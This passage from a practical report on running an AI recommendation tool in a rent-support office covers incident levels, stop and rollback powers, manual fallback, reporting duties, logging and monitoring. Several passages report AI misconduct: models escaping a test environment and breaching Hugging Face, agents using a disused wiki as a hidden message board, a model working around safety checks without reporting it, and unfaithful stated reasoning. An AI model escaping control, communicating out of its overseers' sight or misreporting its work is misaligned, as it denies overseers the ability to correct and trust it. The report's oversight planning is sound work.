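In September 2025, TC260 issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services. According to Zhang and colleagues, it takes ten classes of incident from a national standard and defines four levels of severity. The classes include harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the severity level depends partly on the importance of the service and its data and on business losses. LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) lists four stages of response: preparation, monitoring and early warning, handling, and review and improvement. The approach may spread, since a draft on the same subject at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, comes from China's industry ministry (*2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI*,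 2026).

By those criteria, a wrong "query" would rank low even if a family lost its home, so the rent office needs levels based on what happens to applicants:

| Level | What has happened | Who takes charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wrong recommendation has delayed one applicant who has no eviction date, or a caseworker caught it just in time | The caseworker, who corrects it the same day |
| 2 | A new kind of error appears in several files, a delayed applicant has an eviction date, or the tool has been down for half a day | The caseworkers' manager, who decides within two hours whether to stop the tool |
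| 3 | Someone has lost a home or come to harm, documents have leaked, or letters have gone out that no caseworker approved | The head of housing, who decides the same day whether the tool may continue |

Staff should choose the level from what they know at the time and pick the higher one if in doubt. If they first have to prove that the tool caused the problem, they will lose days. Accepting the residual risk means accepting that, at the earlier guess of 11 evictions a year, the head of housing would face a level 3 decision about once a month.

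### Who may stop the tool, and how

Under TC260's January draft, organisations should plan, before they build anything, how people will be able to take over the application with a single action, return it to an earlier version, and shut it down in an emergency. For major incidents, they should also plan a switch to a backup product or service. People should be able to turn off by hand any machine that moves among them.

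In the rent office, the caseworkers' manager and one deputy should each be able to stop the tool without asking anyone, including the software firm. Restarting it should require the head of housing's signature. Suppose a new model version cannot read bank statements that were scanned sideways, and the office sends 30 "query" letters a day in the official language instead of the usual 12 or so. Each day's delay in stopping the tool would then suspend payments to 18 more households for three weeks. Stopping a tool that turns out to be working properly adds about eight hours of reading a day.

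Staff who dislike the tool could abuse the power to stop it, so someone should review every stop the next day. But the office should not punish anyone for a mistaken stop, or next time the manager will delay stopping the tool to consult colleagues first.

There are several ways to intervene, and each leaves something undone:

- A stop ends new recommendations but does not release the applications that the tool has already paused. Somebody has to lift those pauses.
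- A rollback helps only if the fault came with a change and the supplier still has the old version. The instructions, the list of necessary documents and the scanning software have to go back too, since the old model with the new instructions may be a combination nobody has tested.
- In a takeover, caseworkers sort the applications themselves, which takes time and practice.
- A backup model is a different application with its own errors. Unless the office has tested it on the same files, it exchanges a known fault for unknown ones.

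The rent office should choose to have staff take over, because sorting an application a few hours late harms nobody. A hospital that uses software to read scans at night may have no radiologist on duty to take over, so it would need a tested backup.

The office should also test the switch on an ordinary Wednesday, without warning the caseworkers. The drill should include batch printing, through which three unconfirmed letters went out in the earlier test.

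### Doing the work by hand

Returning to manual reading would take 18 hours and 20 minutes of staff time a day, assuming 100 applications arrive, 90 of them in the official language. A caseworker reads each of those 90 in ten minutes, and someone who reads the other language takes 20 minutes for each of the other ten. With the tool, caseworkers spend six minutes on every file, and readers check two "query" recommendations a day at 20 minutes each.

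| | Official language | Other languages | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 15 h | 3 h 20 min | 18 h 20 min |
| With the tool | 9 h | 1 h 40 min | 10 h 40 min |
| Extra work | 6 h | 1 h 40 min | 7 h 40 min |

A week without the tool would add 38 hours of work, roughly the hours of one full-time caseworker. If the office cannot find an extra caseworker, its staff will have less time for decisions. A caseworker who makes ten decisions in an eight-hour day spends about 42 minutes on each, so the office would decide 11 fewer applications a day and add 55 to the backlog in a week.

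If a file takes 15 minutes instead of ten, the extra work doubles to about 15 hours a day. The office should therefore time some caseworkers on real files before launch, and have them sort by hand one morning a month so they don't forget how.

For an outage of a day or two, staff can use a quicker method. They read only the answer to the new question about when the applicant has to leave, at a minute per file, and decide the urgent cases first. This takes less than two hours a day, but it misses people who left the question blank and attached a court letter instead.

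### When the fault begins with a supplier

The office relies on the AI company to run the model, so an outage or a change to the model can cause an emergency. An outage is the easiest to handle, because everyone notices it and the caseworkers can sort by hand. A changed model is harder to notice, because the tool still produces recommendations that look the same as before. The contract should require the company to give 30 days' notice of a change, provide access to the new version for testing, and keep the old version available for three months. It should also forbid the company from substituting another model without the office's consent.

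A supplier may also withdraw the model. TC260 wants operators to make sure that users have moved elsewhere before a service stops, so that a sudden halt does not harm people or property. The right notice period depends on how long the office needs to test a replacement. A silent trial needs 70 working days just to collect enough files in other languages, so one month's notice is far too short, but six months is reasonable.

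Some incidents happen at an application's suppliers. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others. An office whose tool loaded its model from Hugging Face would have needed to know about the breach quickly.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a severe security incident or a weakness that attackers are exploiting. They must send an initial assessment within 72 hours and a final report later, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). The office can write the same deadlines for warning it into its contract, and extend them to faults that don't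 involve an attacker, such as the sideways bank statements.

The software firm cannot promise the office more than the AI company promises the firm. If the AI company may change the model at two weeks' notice, the firm may be unable to honor a clause that gives the office thirty days' notice. The office should ask to see the AI company's terms with the firm.

### Whom to tell, and how fast

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or to serious harm to property or the environment. The deadlines, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*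 gives them, run from the moment the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement that is widespread across several countries | 2 days |

The provider should report sooner if it has already established a likely link to the AI system, and may send an incomplete report first. Some summaries, such as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, also list five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, but that deadline comes from the code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. In the United States, California gives large developers 24 hours to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents, as Zhang and colleagues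 note.

Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but it has nothing to apply to until the European Union's postponed high-risk rules take effect. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, therefore gives 2 December 2027 as the start of reporting for the uses in Annex III.

The guidance is late too. It was due by August 2025, but the Commission didn't publish a draft until that September. It had not published the final version by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Until then, an office has to plan from the draft and check for changes.

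Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. A small software firm may well not answer on a Saturday, so the office should have the authority's address and reporting form ready.

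If one late payment led to a family's eviction, the draft probably would not require a report unless someone also became seriously ill. The draft accepts indirect harm, such as a loan refused because of a wrong AI credit score, but it would make breaches of fundamental rights reportable only if they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. A tool that keeps stopping payments to people who write in other languages looks more like the draft's example of credit scoring that excludes people with names from a certain region. The draft gives no number for "large scale", so it is unclear whether 200 people in one city are enough. The office should report such a case anyway, since an unnecessary report takes only an afternoon.

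Other duties may also apply. If bank statements leak, the GDPR normally gives the office 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the applicants, so the office must include that step in its own plan.

### Keeping the evidence

The provider must investigate a serious incident, but it must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's draft lists software updates, configuration changes, overwritten data, disabled monitoring tools and modified logs as possible changes of this kind.

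A rollback could easily be one of these. A manager who rushes to restore the old version may destroy the only evidence of what the new one did. The safest order is to switch off the recommendations, copy the affected files and the tool's logs, inform the authority if the incident may be serious, and only then roll back. Caseworkers sort by hand in the meantime, so the delay doesn't harm applicants. The software firm and the AI company hold some of the records, so the contract should let the office order them not to delete anything.

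### Finding and helping the people harmed

The office should not wait for complaints, because some applicants mistake a "query" letter for a refusal and give up. It can list every letter sent since the last day the tool demonstrably worked, put the cases with the earliest eviction dates first, and have a caseworker check each file.

If staff notice the fault with sideways bank statements after two days, they have 60 letters to check, which takes ten hours, and 36 households have had a wrong pause. If they notice after three weeks, they have 450 letters to check, which takes 75 hours, and 270 households have had a wrong pause. If one in twenty of those 270 households is evicted, as guessed earlier, 13 or 14 would lose their homes. Staff must also search for urgent applications marked "standard", which produce no letter.

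When a caseworker finds a wrong pause, the first remedy is to lift it, decide the application that day and tell the landlord the money is coming, which can still prevent an eviction. For families who have already had to move, a good model is the relief without proof of fault that TC260's draft encourages, though the draft proposes it only for serious accidents that injure people. The rent office could pay for two weeks in a guest house. At €80 a night, that is €1,120 per household, or about €12,000 a year for 11 households.

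The city's lawyers may object that payment looks like an admission of guilt and invites false claims. The office can state that relief is not an admission of wrongdoing, just as reporting a serious incident is not one under the EU's code for model developers. False claims are unlikely to be a big problem because the office would pay only if the file contains its own mistaken letter and the family can show an eviction notice.

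### The "wiki incident"

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows how a smaller problem can wait while everyone deals with a larger one. Hennis (2026) relays Reuters's account of it in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*. The incident involved the company's own agents, not a tool in a public office, so the comparison is limited.

A swarm of agents wrote to several public websites, including a disused German-language wiki, and used them as a message board. OpenAI officials knew about this for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the breach at Hugging Face. On 5 September, the company confirmed Reuters' report. It conceded that it had to expand its disclosure practices, and said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour. To address this, it announced a reporting framework that would follow within weeks.

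Hennis argues that the AI Act would not have required a report, because nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and messages on a disused wiki hardly amount to serious harm to property. By contrast, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach to the public and to the EU's AI Office, and said it had handled the breach with an ordinary security response plan. The plan may not fully explain the disclosure, since a breach at another company is much harder to keep quiet.

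A plan with a level for minor incidents would probably have shortened the delay. It could have required staff to tell the websites' owners within a day and publish a short notice within a week, and assigned both tasks to someone not working on the breach. It would not have stopped the agents from writing the first message. The rent office could make the same mistake if a leak of bank statements occupied all its managers while wrong "query" letters piled up. Its plan should therefore name a second person to handle a second incident.

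### The rent office's plan on one page

| When | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Whoever notices | Rings the caseworkers' manager or the deputy, without waiting for proof |
| Within 10 minutes of a decision to stop | The manager or deputy | Switches off recommendations and blocks all "query" letters, including batch printing |
| Within 2 hours | The manager | Sets the level, has the files and logs copied, and tells the software firm to delete nothing |
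| The same day | Caseworkers and readers of other languages | Sort by hand: 18 h 20 min a day, 7 h 40 min more than with the tool (100 applications; 10 minutes each in the official language, 20 in others) |
| Within 24 hours | The head of housing | Informs the firm in writing and, if the incident may be serious, the authority |
| From the next morning | Two caseworkers and an interpreter | Check letters since the last good day, earliest eviction date first, then ring the applicants and lift wrong pauses |
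| Within 3 days of finding a household that lost its home | The head of housing | Pays for temporary accommodation, whoever was at fault |
| Before a restart | A tester from another department | Runs the failed files and a new sample through the repaired tool. The head of housing signs, or sends the project back to the planning stage |

The office should add names and mobile numbers, including those of the firm and the authority, and pin a paper copy to the wall in case the network is down.

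## Keeping records that make decisions traceable

In an emergency, caseworkers have to check every letter sent since the tool was last known to work properly, which they can do only if the office has recorded which letters went out and why. An output log follows one recommendation from the application that came in to the letter that went out. A responsibility record shows who chose the model, the data and the way of running it, who accepted the remaining risk, and on what evidence. The office needs the output log to trace an applicant's three-week wait to the faulty step, and the responsibility record to find out who allowed that step.

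### From a complaint back to its cause

Suppose a self-employed cleaner rings the rent office on 15 March. The form asked for three bank statements and she sent three, but the office has written to ask for three more. A caseworker looks up her case in the output log:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Case 4471, 8 March, 09:12 |
| Input | The form and 14 scanned pages, with the text that the scanning software produced from them |
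| Model | The version that the office tested; no substitute model |
| Instructions | Version 12 |
| Retrieved documents | The list of necessary documents, version of 1 March |
| Tool calls | Opened the list; wrote a recommendation in the file |
| Output | "Query": three statements present, six necessary |
| Human action | A caseworker opened the statements at 09:40 and accepted the recommendation at 09:43 |
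| Result | Letter sent at 11:05, payment paused |

The model counted the statements correctly, and so did the caseworker. The fault is in the list, which since 1 March has demanded six statements from self-employed applicants, while the form still asks for three. The output log doesn't show who changed the list, so the caseworker's manager turns to the responsibility record:

| Decision | Who and when | Evidence at the time |
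|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | The head of housing, 12 November | Tests on old applications |
| Choice of data sources | The assessment team, 20 November | Caseworkers already used the list |
| Way of running the model | The city's IT manager, 3 December | The data protection impact assessment |
| Acceptance of the remaining risk | The head of housing, 25 January, for three months | About 225 wrong delays a year; caseworkers caught 50 of 100 planted errors |
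| Rule for changes: a new model version needs a test, an edit to the list does not | The caseworkers' manager, 28 January | None |
| Change to the list | A policy officer, 1 March | A draft rule that the council has not adopted |

The problem therefore traces back to the manager's decision on 28 January that nobody had to test edits to the list. Correcting the list helps the cleaner, but the office also has to change that rule, or the next edit could cause the same problem for someone else.

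Staff search the output log for letters with the same reason and the same version of the list and find 37 others, so the office can lift all 38 pauses that day. If the log had no field for retrieved documents, staff would have to reopen nearly 160 letters from those two weeks without knowing what to look for. They might also wrongly blame the caseworker, because a log that contained only the recommendation and the caseworker's click would make it look as if the caseworker had approved a bad letter without checking it.

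The responsibility record should include objections too. If someone warned in January that the list changes several times a year, the manager who reviews the rule should see that warning. Staff should write each entry when they make the decision and correct mistakes in a new entry, because after an eviction people will be tempted to edit the old one to make the decision look better.

### The duties to keep records

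Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and substantial changes to the system, and monitor its operation. The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

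There is no such list for the rent tool, so a software firm could probably comply with a log that records much less than the one for case 4471. The office should therefore specify the log's fields in the contract.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires. These duties apply from 2 December 2027, like the other rules for Annex III uses. Six months may be too short for the rent office, because a family that loses its home may take longer than that to find a lawyer. The office should keep the logs for as long as an applicant can still complain or sue.

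The Act's rules on responsibility require less of deployers than of providers. Providers of high-risk systems must set out the responsibilities of their managers and staff as part of their quality management, but deployers have no general duty to record why they chose one model over another.

The January 2026 draft guide from China's TC260 is stronger on this point, though it only makes recommendations. It advises organisations to name a "first responsible person" (第一责任人) for the application's safety and to assign responsibility at every stage, from planning to retirement. It also advises them to record key operations and decisions, including the choice of model, data sources and deployment method, so that they can trace responsibility after a major incident. The same records would explain a smaller problem, such as the cleaner's one-week delay.

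The draft covers output logs in much less detail. It recommends audit and log services for applications in a public cloud, but doesn't list which fields to record or set a minimum period for keeping the logs. When an organisation retires an application, it should archive only the data it needs, for a stated time, in isolated storage with limited access.

The draft ISO/IEC standard adds that somebody should be responsible for making sure the documents are available. In many offices, the person who knows where a decision is filed may have changed jobs a few months later.

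### What a log can't show

A log records the model's input and output, but not why that input led to that output. To find out, testers usually run the case again with one thing changed. Because a language model's answers can vary from run to run, they could give it the cleaner's file 20 times with the new list and 20 times with the old one. If the model recommends "query" every time with the new list and never with the old one, the change of list is almost certainly the cause, although 20 runs without a "query" are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14% under the old list.

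This shows what the answer depends on, but not how the model arrived at it. That is usually enough to correct a payment. But testers need the old model version, which the rent office's contract guarantees for only three months after a change. TC260's draft calls for organisations to destroy model files and settings at retirement, so that nobody can load them again. Testers have to rerun any disputed cases before the old version becomes unavailable.

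The tool also writes a short reason for each recommendation, and some models write pages of reasoning before they answer. This text is not a reliable explanation to keep on file, because a model can produce a plausible reason that had little to do with its answer. When researchers put a hint in a question to steer models towards an answer, the models often followed the hint but produced text that justified the answer on other grounds. For example, the rent tool might write "statements incomplete" about a file when clumsy grammar changed the recommendation.

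The office should therefore treat the tool's stated reason as a lead to check. If the tool reports that the March statement is missing, a caseworker can look for it. If someone suspects that the applicant's grammar affected the result, a tester can rewrite the letter in smoother language, keep the facts the same and run the file again.

Agents make the log much longer. The rent tool takes two steps for each application, but an agent that also searched court records and wrote to landlords might take 60. With 100 applications a day, that makes 6,000 entries, and nobody will read them all. It helps to attach the case number to every step, including those of helper agents, and to have staff look first at actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a letter. Software can scan the rest for unusual patterns, but it may miss a kind of error nobody has thought of.

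Record entries should come from the mail system and the case-management program rather than from the agent's own account of its work. Anthropic found that its model had occasionally worked around safety checks, and an agent that does this might not report it.

The hardest conflict is between traceability and privacy. If the log copies every file, and the average file has forty pages, after a year the office will have a second collection of a million pages, including court papers and records of rent arrears and clinic payments. A thief could get all of it by breaking into one place. The log also shows how many minutes each caseworker spent on each file, which a manager could use to rank them, although the office has ruled this out.

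The office can reduce the problem by storing a reference to each document and a digital fingerprint, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the document. This works only while the case file exists, since nobody can recover a deleted bank statement from its fingerprint. The office should store scanned text in full, because the model receives that text rather than the page, and a misread date would otherwise leave no trace. It could keep the text for the complaint period and the times and version numbers for longer. It should also record who opens the log, and let managers search it by caseworker only when there is a specific complaint.

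### When the model's maker can't reconstruct a use

The fields for case 4471 come from several organisations. The AI company may have only a request from the software firm, with no record of what the caseworker did next, and it may delete the request after a few weeks.

A model's maker may know little about how its model is used, as a disputed military case shows. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike on an elementary school in the city of Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), the US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which ran Anthropic's model Claude alongside other AI tools, to help choose targets.

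Accounts of the cause differ. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but that the Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people who worked from old information. Torpey (2026) reports in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* that Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

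Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about the strike in June. He replied that the company had no access and that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He still thought that a human had made the final decision, which is Anthropic's principle for such uses. The Next Web objects that he couldn't know this without knowing how the military had used the model. It remains unknown whether Claude had any role in the strike.

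A model's maker may therefore be unable to reconstruct how the model was used, even after a catastrophe. Wartime secrecy makes this worse, but an ordinary supplier may also lack the records. The rent office should keep its own copy of the output log, or at least have a contractual right to get the firm's records within a day. It can test this before launch by asking for the complete log of one randomly chosen case.

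### What to publish and what to show only to regulators

The assessment is also a record, and the office has to decide who may read it. Canada makes federal departments publish their results, while under the AI Act public bodies need only enter a summary in the EU database. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a non-public part of the database, although people in those settings have particular trouble finding out that a system made a mistake. ISO/IEC suggest making the documentation available to interested parties "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the organisation.

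The rent office could divide its records like this:

| Record | The public | The applicant | Regulators and auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, suppliers and role of the AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Error rates by group, measures and remaining risk | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the test files |
| Responsibility record | Senior posts and their decisions | The same, plus whom to contact | In full, with names and objections |
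| Output log | No | Their own case | Any case they need |
| Tests with hidden instructions, and filter settings | Only that the office ran the tests, and when | The same | In full |
| Suppliers' confidential documents | No | No | Yes |

The strongest reason to publish the error rates is that outsiders can compare them with what they see. If the office has reported two wrong delays a month, an advice charity with thirty clients whose payments have stopped will know something is wrong. The software firm may call the rates a trade secret, so the contract should state that the office owns its test results and may publish them.

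The office has reason to withhold the exact wording that its filter blocks, because a fraudster could write around it. That reason doesn't apply to the error rates, since nobody can get a payment by knowing that the tool wrongly delays 8% of applications in other languages.

Publication could also make assessors less candid. A team that expects the local newspaper to quote "11 evictions a year" may look for a lower estimate or leave the figure out. Keeping the whole assessment secret would avoid that pressure, but would protect a head of housing who had accepted a risk that the city's residents would not have accepted. It would be better to publish the figures and the decision, and give the team's discussions and drafts only to the regulator. The published version should list what the office left out and why, so that a journalist or a charity can challenge the omissions.

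Applicants need less general information than the public summary gives, but more detail about their own case. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in decisions that significantly affect them. The office should explain a "query" too, even though it might argue that a query is not yet a decision. The explanation should be in the applicant's language: "Our software asked you for six statements because our list was wrong. Three are enough, and we have restarted your payment."

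Statistics can reveal who someone is when they describe a small group. If only four people applied in a particular language last year and the office reports that the tool delayed one of them, their neighbours may guess who it was. For groups this small, the public version should combine the figures for several languages, while the regulator sees them separately.

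## Monitoring, reassessing and retiring the application

The rent office can use an output log to explain one delayed payment. But somebody has to total the entries regularly and compare them with the pre-launch test results to notice that such delays are becoming more common. Those results describe the tool, the applicants and the caseworkers at the time of testing, and all three will change.

### What to measure, and who reads it

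Offices get little help with this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in 2025. Workshop participants said they had no trusted standards and often did not know what to monitor. Many systems also lack a baseline, and the right answers for live cases may arrive late, cost a lot or never become available. The rent office is better off than most because it has an error rate for each group from its own tests.

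| Figure | What it can reveal | Who reads it | What may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong "query" recommendations, by language | The model or the applicants' documents have changed | The caseworkers' manager and the head of the interpreting service, weekly | The office switches off "query" for one language |
| Recommendations that caseworkers override | Caseworkers have stopped checking | A tester from another department, monthly | Caseworkers get more minutes per file |
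| Complaints and unanswered letters, by language | Applicants do not understand the letter | The head of housing, monthly | The office rewrites the letter |
| Appeals that applicants win | The tool and the caseworkers share a mistake, such as a wrong list of documents | The policy officer, monthly | The office corrects the list |
| Volume, languages, document types and new uses | The applications no longer resemble the test files, or staff use the tool for other work | The project manager, quarterly | The office tests again or blocks the new use |

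The number of overrides is easy to misread. If caseworkers still catch half of the errors, they should reject about four wrong "query" recommendations a week in the official language. If they reject only one, the tool may have improved, or the caseworkers may have stopped checking. The office can find out which by having a second caseworker re-read 20 of the roughly 60 "query" recommendations each week, which takes just over three hours.

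Complaints can miss problems because some applicants give up without complaining. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that people ignore automatic surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. The office should therefore also count the letters that get no reply.

Whoever reads a monitoring figure should be able to act on it, and should record each time what they changed or why they changed nothing. If a figure could lead to the project being ended, the project manager should not be the only person who reads it.

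### When to reassess

Some changes are too large for a correction here and there, and the office has to reopen the assessment. The three main texts differ on when:

| Event | ISO/IEC 42005 | January 2026 draft guide | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council wants to use the tool for heating grants too | Consider reassessment, and do it before the change | Test whether the safeguards still work; if they fail, return to planning | Update the elements that change |
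| The firm installs a new model | The same | The same if the change is significant; for a small change in risk, test and adjust | Update if the office considers an element out of date |
| A year passes without any known change | Follow the interval the organisation has set | Repeat the tests | Nothing |

ISO/IEC have the longest list of triggers. It covers changes in the intended use, the users, customers' expectations, the data, the system's complexity, performance or surroundings, the law, contracts, internal policies, the people affected, and the places and sectors in which the organisation works. Assessing a change beforehand is sensible because the office can still reject it. But the office can't do this for changes it neither controls nor expects, such as a sudden rise in applications after a factory closes.

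The yearly tests that TC260 recommends would catch some of these. After a major incident, or a significant change in the application's setting, capability or scale, the organisation first repeats the tests to check that its safety design still works. It returns to the planning stage only if the design fails, which saves a lot of work. However, a project manager may be tempted to classify every change as minor.

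Article 27 is the weakest of the three. In the text that RGPD reproduces, the deployer must update the information when it "considers" that an element has changed or is out of date. A new model may double the risk to applicants while the office's description of its work process remains accurate. The European Commission expects deployers to make these updates in its new template, but they can't learn from a form when to check for changes.

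The rent office should therefore write its own triggers, with a response to each:

- After any edit to the instructions or the list of necessary documents, it runs a short fixed test the same day.
- Before a new version of the model or the scanning software goes live, it runs the fixed test and has readers check some translations.
- If the share of applications in other languages rises from 10% to 15%, it tests new files in the languages that have grown.
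- Before any new use, or a change in the rules on rent support, it reassesses the parts that the change affects.
- After a household loses its home because of the tool, it tests the control measures and returns to planning if they have failed.
- Every twelve months, it repeats the full test with new files.

### When the supplier changes the model

A change of model is the hardest trigger to notice, because someone outside the office makes it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether the same numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the later version was less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step.

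The problem continued after GPT-4. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025. Both used the same access route and conversations with a simulated user prone to delusions. Harmful behaviour outnumbered helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, and the ratio was roughly reversed in October. The August results came from an earlier benchmark, so differences in how the two teams ran the tests may explain some of the gap.

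Announced upgrades are easier to study. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 questions testing advanced knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. They asked each model every question 50 times, changing only the model's name in the request. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and chance was unlikely to explain the change.

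GPT-5.5's average score was 1.9 to 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4's in all three subjects, but the newer model was reliably worse on 5% to 8.3% of the questions. Xu and Wu chose tests that were neither trivial nor impossible for the models, so the share of questions that get worse may be smaller in routine office work.

Averages can hide the harm that the rent office worries about. Suppose a new version lowers the rate of wrong "query" recommendations from 2% to 1.2% in the official language and raises it from 8% to 11% in other languages. The yearly total of such recommendations falls from 650 to 545, but the number in other languages rises from 200 to 275.

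The format of the model's output can change too. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A caseworker would hardly notice if the model wrote "Recommendation: query" instead of "query", but the case-management program might not put the file in any queue.

### Pinning a version

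The usual protection is version pinning, in which the software firm requests one fixed version of the model instead of a general name that the AI company can redirect to a newer one. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine AI companies disclose. All nine offer model names with a date or version number, but only five document a version that customers can pin. DeepSeek kept one model name for 19 months while the system behind it went through ten releases.

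Pinning the model also doesn't stop the AI company from changing its classifiers, standing instructions or routing of requests. None of the nine companies lets an outsider verify that the model answering a request is the one in its safety evaluation. Such verification is technically possible, because the hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a code computed from its contents. Until the AI companies offer something similar, the office has to rely on the contract and its own tests.

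A pinned version also stops working when the AI company shuts it down. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) estimates, from changes to open-source software, that 82% of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Only 40% of the late changes repaired something that had broken in service, so some of this software was probably not in active use.

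Failures after a shutdown are not always obvious. One application that identified dog breeds hid the error and always answered "Golden Retriever". A rent tool with the same flaw might mark every application "standard", and caseworkers could assume that no unusual applications had come in that week.

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, but the office's silent trial takes longer than 60 days. The office therefore also needs a test it can complete in an afternoon when the model changes.

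### A fixed regression test

A regression test checks whether something that used to work still works. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of important cases, including earlier failures, whenever the model, the instructions or the document retrieval changes. The new answers can be worded differently from the old ones, as long as they contain no new errors. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) adds a gate that automatically blocks an update if it doesn't meet standards the deployer set in advance.

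The rent office could keep a fixed test set of 300 old applications: 150 in other languages, 100 in the official language and 50 difficult ones, such as those with sideways bank statements and the self-employed cleaner's file. The tool would process each file five times, because its answers vary, and the office would record the most common recommendation. Nobody would have to read the files again, because the right answers are already on record.

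*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of the change between version t and the next:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the recommendation that version t gives for file x, so D is the share of files whose recommendation changes. If 24 of the 300 change, D is 8%. Suppose the new version corrects 14 old errors and makes 10 new ones. It makes four fewer errors overall, but if eight of the new errors are on files in other languages, the office should reject the update.

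The office should first run the old version twice, because random variation alone may change a few recommendations. It also has to check the content of the answers, because D stays at zero when the translation gets worse but the recommendation stays the same. A reader could compare 20 translations with the originals.

A gate can't stop a silent update, because nobody asks the office to approve it. The office should therefore run the fixed test every Monday, even when no one has announced a change, and should not show the test files to the software firm. *RADE* also recommends testing with fresh cases, which the office's yearly test can supply.

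### An alarm for the weekly count

The fixed test would miss a change in the documents applicants submit, such as a new court form, so the office also has to monitor applications as they come in.

About 48 applications a week arrive in another language. Someone who reads the language could re-read them all and count the wrong "query" recommendations. Readers already check every "query" in these languages, about ten a week, so the count takes no extra time. Reading the other 38 takes nearly 13 hours, but it also reveals urgent applications that the tool marked "standard".

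The office accepted an 8% error rate here because the readers stop these errors before a letter goes out. A rise still matters because it gives the readers more to catch, and because the same fault may affect the official language, where caseworkers caught only half of the planted errors.

At 8%, the office should expect 3.84 errors a week (48 × 0.08), but chance will produce more in some weeks. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least k errors is:

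P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(48, i) × 0.08ⁱ × 0.92⁴⁸⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 48

C(48, i) is the number of ways to choose i files out of 48. The probability of nine or more errors is 1.3%, so an alarm set at nine would sound by chance about once in 18 months. If the error rate doubles to 16%, the alarm sounds in 36% of weeks, and the average wait for an alarm is 1 ÷ 0.36, or about three weeks.

A lower threshold reveals the problem sooner but causes more false alarms. The table is based on the assumption that each false alarm takes two working days, one for a tester to look for the cause and one for the extra sorting by hand.

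| Alarm at | False alarms a year | Working days lost a year | Chance of an alarm each week at 16% | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 errors | 9.5 | 19 | 80% | 1.2 weeks |
| 7 errors | 4.5 | 9 | 67% | 1.5 weeks |
| 8 errors | 1.8 | 4 | 51% | 2.0 weeks |
| 9 errors | 0.7 | 1 | 36% | 2.8 weeks |
| 10 errors | 0.2 | Less than 1 | 23% | 4.3 weeks |

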